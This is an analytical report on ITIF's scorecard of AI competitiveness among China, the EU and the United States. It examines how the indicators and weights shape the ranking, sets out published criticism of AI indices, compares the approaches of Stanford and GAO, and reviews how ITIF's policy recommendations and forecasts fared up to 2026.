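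The more interesting result is that China gained on the United States in more than half of the updated indicators, while the American lead in the total grew from 11.9 points to 12.6. ITIF explains this by the strong American performance on heavily weighted indicators such as venture capital and private equity funding. The arithmetic confirms how much this one indicator mattered:

| Venture capital and private equity funding | China | EU | United States |
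| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 and 2018 | $13.5 billion | $2.8 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Score out of 5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 2019 only | $5.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $14.3 billion |
| Score out of 5 (calculated here) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

Before rounding, China lost about 0.8 points and the United States gained about 0.5. If the funding scores had stayed the same, the American lead would have shrunk to about 11.2 points instead of growing (calculated here).

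Chinese AI firms raised slightly more in 2019 than in 2018 ($5.6 billion compared with $5.4 billion). American firms raised almost $4 billion more, which explains part of the change. The rest comes from replacing a two-year period with a single year, which removed 2017, an unusually strong year for China. If ITIF had added 2019 to the earlier two years, China would have scored 1.7 on the indicator and lost only about 0.3 points (calculated here).

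I think either period is reasonable. A single recent year better reflects current conditions, and the decline of China's venture capital boom was real. But the longer period is less sensitive to a few deals, and changing the period between editions makes it hard to tell how much of the change in the score reflects a real change.

The scores are similarly sensitive to semiconductor sales. The United States went from six to eight of the top 15 firms, while China went from one to none. By this report's calculation, that added 0.4 points to the American score and subtracted 0.2 from China's, although ITIF notes that the American share of the global semiconductor market had stayed between 45 and 50 percent for more than a decade.

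### Criticism of AI indices

Much of the published criticism is about other indices, so it applies to the scorecard only where the methods are similar. Chatham House, a British international affairs institute, argues that AI "readiness" and "capacity" are ambiguous concepts that indices can measure only through inconsistent proxies. It names indices by the consultancy Oxford Insights, Stanford University and Tortoise Media, but not ITIF's scorecard.

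One of its examples is the Oxford Insights index, which gave equal weight to ten indicators, so having a national AI strategy counted as much as the national rate of internet use. ITIF's unequal weights avoid this problem but rely more on the authors' judgment.

Chatham House also criticizes self-reported data. The Stanford and Tortoise indices use data from LinkedIn profiles, where some users exaggerate their AI skills. Stanford's adoption figures come from a voluntary survey of executives by the consultancy McKinsey, which doesn't release the raw data. ITIF's scorecard doesn't use the LinkedIn data, but its adoption category is based on a survey of managers. The objection therefore applies to the category that matters most for China's score.

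Its criticism of counting "AI players" also applies to ITIF's scorecard. Some indices count a leading research university and a small venture as one player each, and ITIF similarly counts each start-up once.

A broader objection is that the scorecard omits some relevant factors, in effect giving them a weight of zero. Chatham House suggests that the rule of law, economic equality, a free press and education outside science and engineering might better indicate whether a country can use AI for the common good, but none of these is an indicator in the scorecard. Leaving them out is defensible if the aim is to measure commercial and technical strength, but a high score is then weak evidence of whether a country uses AI well.

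In *Global indicators and AI policy* (2023), the political scientist Tero Erkkilä examines how seven indices of competitiveness, innovation, human capital and AI influence one another. ITIF's scorecard isn't among them. The paper finds that the indices increasingly share data and concepts, so new AI indices resemble older competitiveness indices and frame AI policy as a contest for talent and economic advantage. This can draw attention away from alternatives such as regulation or AI ethics.

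The scorecard explicitly treats AI as a race. It took its paper counts and citation data from the AI Index, a Stanford project that also publishes a country ranking, and both rankings use the same list of the 500 fastest supercomputers. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent measurements.

*Assessing the state of AI R&D in the US, China, and Europe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the only source here that mentions the scorecard's publisher, the Center for Data Innovation. It does so while calling for more work on a solid index of AI R&D. The post argues against the common practice of relying on a single analysis and instead reviews the literature on the most important indicators.

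### The case for an index, and Stanford's adjustable weights

The main argument for a composite index is that informal comparisons also depend on weights but usually don't state them. For example, the United States leads in citations per paper and China in the number of papers, so anyone judging which country is stronger in research has to weigh one measure against the other. The scorecard states its weights, so readers can test them.

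In *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) also make the practical case that governments need measures of national progress to identify effective policies, and companies need them to decide where to invest. A well-known precedent is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which has combined health, education and income since 1990. Puerta Pereira, in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, likewise credits AI indices with informing policy and revealing gaps in national capabilities. That review covers nine AI indices, but not ITIF's scorecard.

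Fattorini and colleagues also recognize the risk of oversimplification. They cite OECD and European Commission guidance that calls for robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under reasonable changes in method. The table of alternative weights above is a simple check of this kind.

Stanford's tool lets users do this themselves. It compares 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups, called pillars. It first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest:

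$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{country's value} - \text{lowest value}}{\text{highest value} - \text{lowest value}}$$

Each pillar's score is a weighted average of its indicators, and the total score is a weighted average of the pillars. Four senior members of the team each chose weights separately, and the tool uses the median of their choices as the default. Users can change the weight of each indicator and pillar with sliders that run from 0 to 10.

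Stanford's scoring differs from ITIF's in more than the sliders. Its formula stretches the differences on every indicator to the full scale, even when the countries are close together. If it were applied to just the three regions' supercomputers, China would score 100, the United States 19 and the EU 0 (calculated here). Under ITIF's rule, their shares are 51, 27 and 22 percent, and neither result is more correct.

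Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that their tool's rankings "heavily rely" on the weights. They gave less weight to pillars with poor international data, including education and responsible AI, even though they considered these important. The tool's default weights therefore reflect both a pillar's importance and the quality of its data. ITIF doesn't describe a similar adjustment, and it gave the maximum weight to both adoption indicators even though it estimated the EU's figures from very few countries.

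The sliders only change the weights of indicators that are already in the tool. Stanford left out the share of businesses using AI because the available surveys covered too few countries, so a user who thinks adoption should decide the ranking can't test that view there. Fattorini and colleagues also warn that an outlier can move a country's annual rank, and they plan to add averages over three or five years. Such averages would have reduced the swing in ITIF's venture funding scores.

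With the default weights, the United States is also well ahead of China in Stanford's ranking. Small changes in the weights matter mainly for the countries below the top two or three, whose scores are close together. ITIF's scorecard shows a similar pattern, though it compares only three competitors. Most changes in its weights leave first place unchanged, but second place depends much more on how the index treats adoption and data.

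## Use in policy debates and how its forecasts fared

News coverage reported the overall ranking but little of the method behind it. VentureBeat, covering the launch in August 2019, gave the three totals and the winner of each category, but not the size-adjusted scores that put the EU ahead of China. TechCentral.ie's *Europe lags China and US in AI* (2019) called China "a close second," although China trailed the United States by 11.9 points and led the EU by only 8.8. The New Economy's *US leads AI race but China is hot on its heels* said the United States "could soon lose top spot to China," whereas ITIF had written only that the order could change in coming years.

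ITIF's own publicity for the 2021 update also claimed more than the totals supported. In *EU Drops Behind in the Global AI Race*, Castro said the EU was "faltering," although its total had fallen by only 0.2 points (calculated here). The individual indicators supported the claim better. The EU had gained on the United States in only slightly more than a quarter of the updated indicators, and it had fallen further behind in funding deals, acquisitions and well-funded start-ups.

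### Citations in government documents

Searches of congressional testimony, Congressional Research Service (CRS) reports and documents from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, found no citation of the scorecard, though one may exist. Both agencies had other sources for the same comparisons. CRS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 overview for lawmakers, relied on Stanford's AI Index to compare research and investment across the three regions. A staff memo among the papers of NSCAI (2020) compares reports by Elsevier, Tsinghua University and the AI Index. ITIF had used data from all three, so similar numbers in a government paper aren't evidence that it drew on the scorecard.

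The clearest official use came in May 2026 from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a guide for analysts assessing how competitive the United States is in AI. It collects indicators from seven example frameworks, including ITIF's 2021 update. By this report's count, GAO cites the update for 28 indicators, and for 24 of those it cites no other framework. Castro was also one of 24 experts at GAO's meetings in June 2025.

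GAO did more than cite the report in passing, but it didn't adopt ITIF's scores or weights or rank countries itself. The evidence that the ranking drew press attention is much stronger than the evidence that it changed a policy.

### What became of the recommendations

The 2019 scorecard ends with more than 60 recommendations, by this report's count, so some were likely to match later policy even if no one in government had read it. Lawmakers were also writing many AI bills. The Center's later *U.S. AI Policy Report Card* (Omaar, 2022) counted 130 in 2021, up from 1 in 2015.

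ITIF asked Congress to pass two AI research bills. The Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act would have allocated $2.2 billion over five years, and the Growing Artificial Intelligence Through Research Act would have directed the president to set up a national initiative to coordinate federal AI research. Neither passed under its own name, but Congress included a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act in the defense law for fiscal year 2021, and that act did much of what the second bill had proposed.

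Both bills were already before Congress when ITIF endorsed them, so the later law is weak evidence of ITIF's influence. Federal research funding was also growing before the law passed. According to the Congressional Research Service, nondefense agencies requested $1.5 billion for AI research and development for fiscal year 2021, up from $1.1 billion the year before.

The recommendation to pass the AI in Government Act fared best. Congress enacted the bill in December 2020 as part of a large spending law, and it included the AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration that ITIF had highlighted. Here too, ITIF had backed an existing bill, and there is no evidence that its support was decisive.

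ITIF wanted more employment-based green cards and no limits on how many go to people from any one country. The House had passed a bill removing the country limits in July 2019, a month before the scorecard came out. The Senate passed a different version in December 2020, but the two chambers never agreed on a single bill. In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers temporarily. GAO includes visa costs among its indicators because high fees may deter top talent.

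For years the EU kept the GDPR's main limits on data use, and in 2024 it added a separate AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, partly to make it easier to develop AI with personal data. The proposal was close to what ITIF had asked for six years earlier, but it also came after similar complaints from many other organizations.

US policy on export controls mostly went against ITIF's advice. ITIF had urged the Commerce Department to avoid "overly burdensome" restrictions on AI technology, arguing that foreign companies would take the lost sales and American companies would have less money for research. In October 2022 the department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later.

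The controls have also loosened at times. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. But a rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had been using such data centers abroad to access Nvidia chips without importing them.

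ITIF's prediction that foreign suppliers would step in doesn't seem to have come true so far for the most advanced chips. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to these chips entirely. ITIF's hardware chapter had described the United States' leverage. In 2018, a US ban on supplying parts and software nearly put the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE out of business.

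ITIF's general preference for light regulation has fared better in the United States. As of June 2025, Congress had enacted no law establishing broad authority to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### The objection to a race

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies, has argued that these companies use the idea of a race with China to resist regulation. In *Is There an AI Cold War?* (2021), Joanna Bryson and Helena Malikova examined international AI patents and the market value of the companies holding them, and found that the data did not support the idea of two superpowers far ahead of everyone else. They also worried that this idea could be used to obstruct regulation.

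This objection applies more to ITIF's policy advice than to its data. The scorecard included Europe, which most analyses left out, according to *Assessing the state of AI R&D in the US, China, and Europe*. The same post says that many Americans believed their country was "losing" to China. ITIF's tables showed the opposite and could have calmed some of that fear.

ITIF does, however, argue against regulation on competitive grounds. In the 2021 press release, Castro warned that the EU's "focus on constraining AI" would reduce its competitiveness and productivity. He may be right, but the scorecard can't establish this, because its only indicator of regulation rests on the authors' own judgment and none of the others measures the harm that regulation might prevent.

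"Who Is Winning the AI Race: China, the EU or the United States?" argues that falling behind harms a country's economy and security. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) partly agrees. It warns that countries that fall behind risk losing economic advantages and global influence, and that losing top researchers to other countries weakens the countries they leave. But GAO also says that cooperation can make countries more competitive, citing an October 2025 agreement between the United States and Japan to align their AI standards.

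It also recommends that analysts consider the harms of developing and deploying AI faster, whichever country is ahead. Data centers could use up to 9 percent of US electricity by 2030, workers could lose their jobs, and cyberattacks on AI systems could cause disruption. None of these harms would lower a region's score in ITIF's ranking. I think this is a stronger criticism than the complaint about the word "race," because it would apply even if ITIF had chosen a more neutral title.

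The scorecard can hardly be blamed for the race narrative, since the American and Chinese governments had both declared their ambitions to lead before it came out. The language has become more intense since then. At a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), the chairman called AI "the space race of the 21st century" and spoke of a new Cold War. The administration's AI Action Plan, as quoted by The Hill, describes "a race to achieve global dominance." There is no evidence that the scorecard caused either statement.

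### China's progress and Europe's position

According to the 2019 scorecard, China was rapidly catching up. In 2021 Castro forecast more specifically that, without significant policy changes, China would probably "eventually close the gap" with the United States, while the EU would remain well behind. The forecast about China is almost impossible to disprove because it has no deadline, but it is possible to check whether the gap has been shrinking.

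China has narrowed the gap with the United States in AI models. Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe, but the US advantage in quality was shrinking quickly. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the United States had "a comfortable lead" in 2020 and that the gap "had begun to close significantly" by 2024, according to The Siasat Daily's *Trump adviser warns China closing AI gap, presses Congress for action*.

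Kratsios was asking Congress for legislation and funding at the time, so he had a reason to stress the threat. ITIF's statements call for the same caution. Its founder told a House committee in April 2026 that American leadership was "by no means assured" (Atkinson (2026), in *Comments to the House Oversight Committee Regarding Artificial Intelligence and American Power*).

The research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. As of December 2026, the strongest public models still come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. China has therefore come much closer than its score of 32.0 against 44.6 for the United States might suggest. The two measures aren't directly comparable, though, because most of ITIF's indicators measure resources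 and activity, not the quality of AI systems.

The forecast for Europe has held up well so far, at least for leading models. It was also the easier forecast to get right, because it predicted that Europe's position would not change.

ITIF also cited the Allen Institute's projection that China would pass the United States in its share of the most-cited 10 percent of AI papers by 2020 and of the top 1 percent by 2025. In the institute's analysis, the American share of the top 10 percent was 47 percent in 1982 and the Chinese share was about zero, but the two were close in 2018.

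The first part of the forecast appears to have been about right. Nikkei Asia reported in 2023, using Elsevier data, that China had about 70 percent more papers than the United States in the top 10 percent by citations in 2021. The Congressional Research Service notes that China first passed the United States in its share of AI journal citations in 2020, although the United States had consistently produced more cited conference papers over the previous decade. Conferences are very important in AI, so the result could depend on which publications are counted.

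The second part is harder to judge. The AI Index found that the United States still had more of the 100 most-cited AI papers in each year from 2021 to 2023, but these are far less than 1 percent of the total, and papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations.

### What the indicators left out

None of the 30 indicators measured how well a region's best AI models performed or how much computing power went into training them. This omission is more understandable for 2019 than it would be today, because large general-purpose models were only beginning to attract attention. Still, a company could release the best model in the world without raising its region's score, unless the release also led to something like more funding or more papers.

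The scorecard's closest substitute for a measure of AI training capacity was the list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, on which the United States had only a modest lead over China in total performance. Many companies don't submit the clusters they use to train AI to that list. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on AI computing clusters, the United States had about 75 percent of the recorded performance and China had 15 percent. These shares are uncertain because the data covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power, but they suggest that the supercomputer list is a poor guide to who can train the largest models.

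GAO's collection of indicators fills much of this gap. Its software group includes counts of notable models, contributions to top-performing models on public leaderboards and the estimated computing power used to train notable models. None of that group's indicators come from ITIF. GAO also suggests looking at data centers and electric grid capacity.

### How GAO chooses indicators

Unlike ITIF, GAO tells analysts to start with a specific outcome that policymakers care about, such as higher productivity or better public services. The analysts then choose indicators, analyze the data and develop policy options. A country could therefore do well in one assessment and badly in another.

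GAO divides indicators into drivers, which help cause an outcome, and signals, which show progress toward it. For example, research spending can be a driver of AI development, while papers and patents are signals. ITIF adds both kinds together. If venture funding leads to more start-ups, a region earns points for the funding and again for the start-ups. This gives extra weight to whatever the indicators have in common, which isn't necessarily a mistake, but GAO advises analysts to check for such overlaps.

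GAO illustrates the method with analysts who want to rank countries by their influence on global AI standards. They first consider membership in the International Organization for Standardization, but only full members can vote on standards, so they use the level of participation instead. They also find no data on research spending for AI alone, so they use total research spending, much as ITIF used all software R&D. Choosing an outcome first makes it easier to judge whether a proxy is relevant, but analysts may still lack the data they need.

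The analysts then test whether the ranking changes under other weights, scoring formulas and ways of combining the indicators. GAO asks, among other things, whether strength in one area should offset weakness in another. In ITIF's total it always does, and China's second place depended on this. A simple sum would be the wrong method if a country needed at least moderate strength in every area to succeed.

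GAO also surveyed experts about what matters most in developing and deploying AI, and 57 responded. They overwhelmingly ranked research first for development, followed by data, but their answers for deployment were spread more evenly. ITIF gave data 25 points and research only 15, although its separate "development" category includes patents, which GAO counts under research. The survey suggests that one set of weights may not suit both countries trying to build the best models and those trying to use them widely. It doesn't show that ITIF's weights were wrong, since GAO asked experts to rank factors, not assign points to them.

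GAO's approach also has a drawback, because it leaves the choice of outcome, indicators and weights to each team of analysts. Two teams could both follow the framework and reach different rankings. The Atlantic Council argues for a consistent set of baseline indicators, warning that policymakers might otherwise design ineffective or short-sighted policies. ITIF's fixed list provides that consistency, so readers can see what changed between 2019 and 2021, even if the list no longer includes everything that matters.
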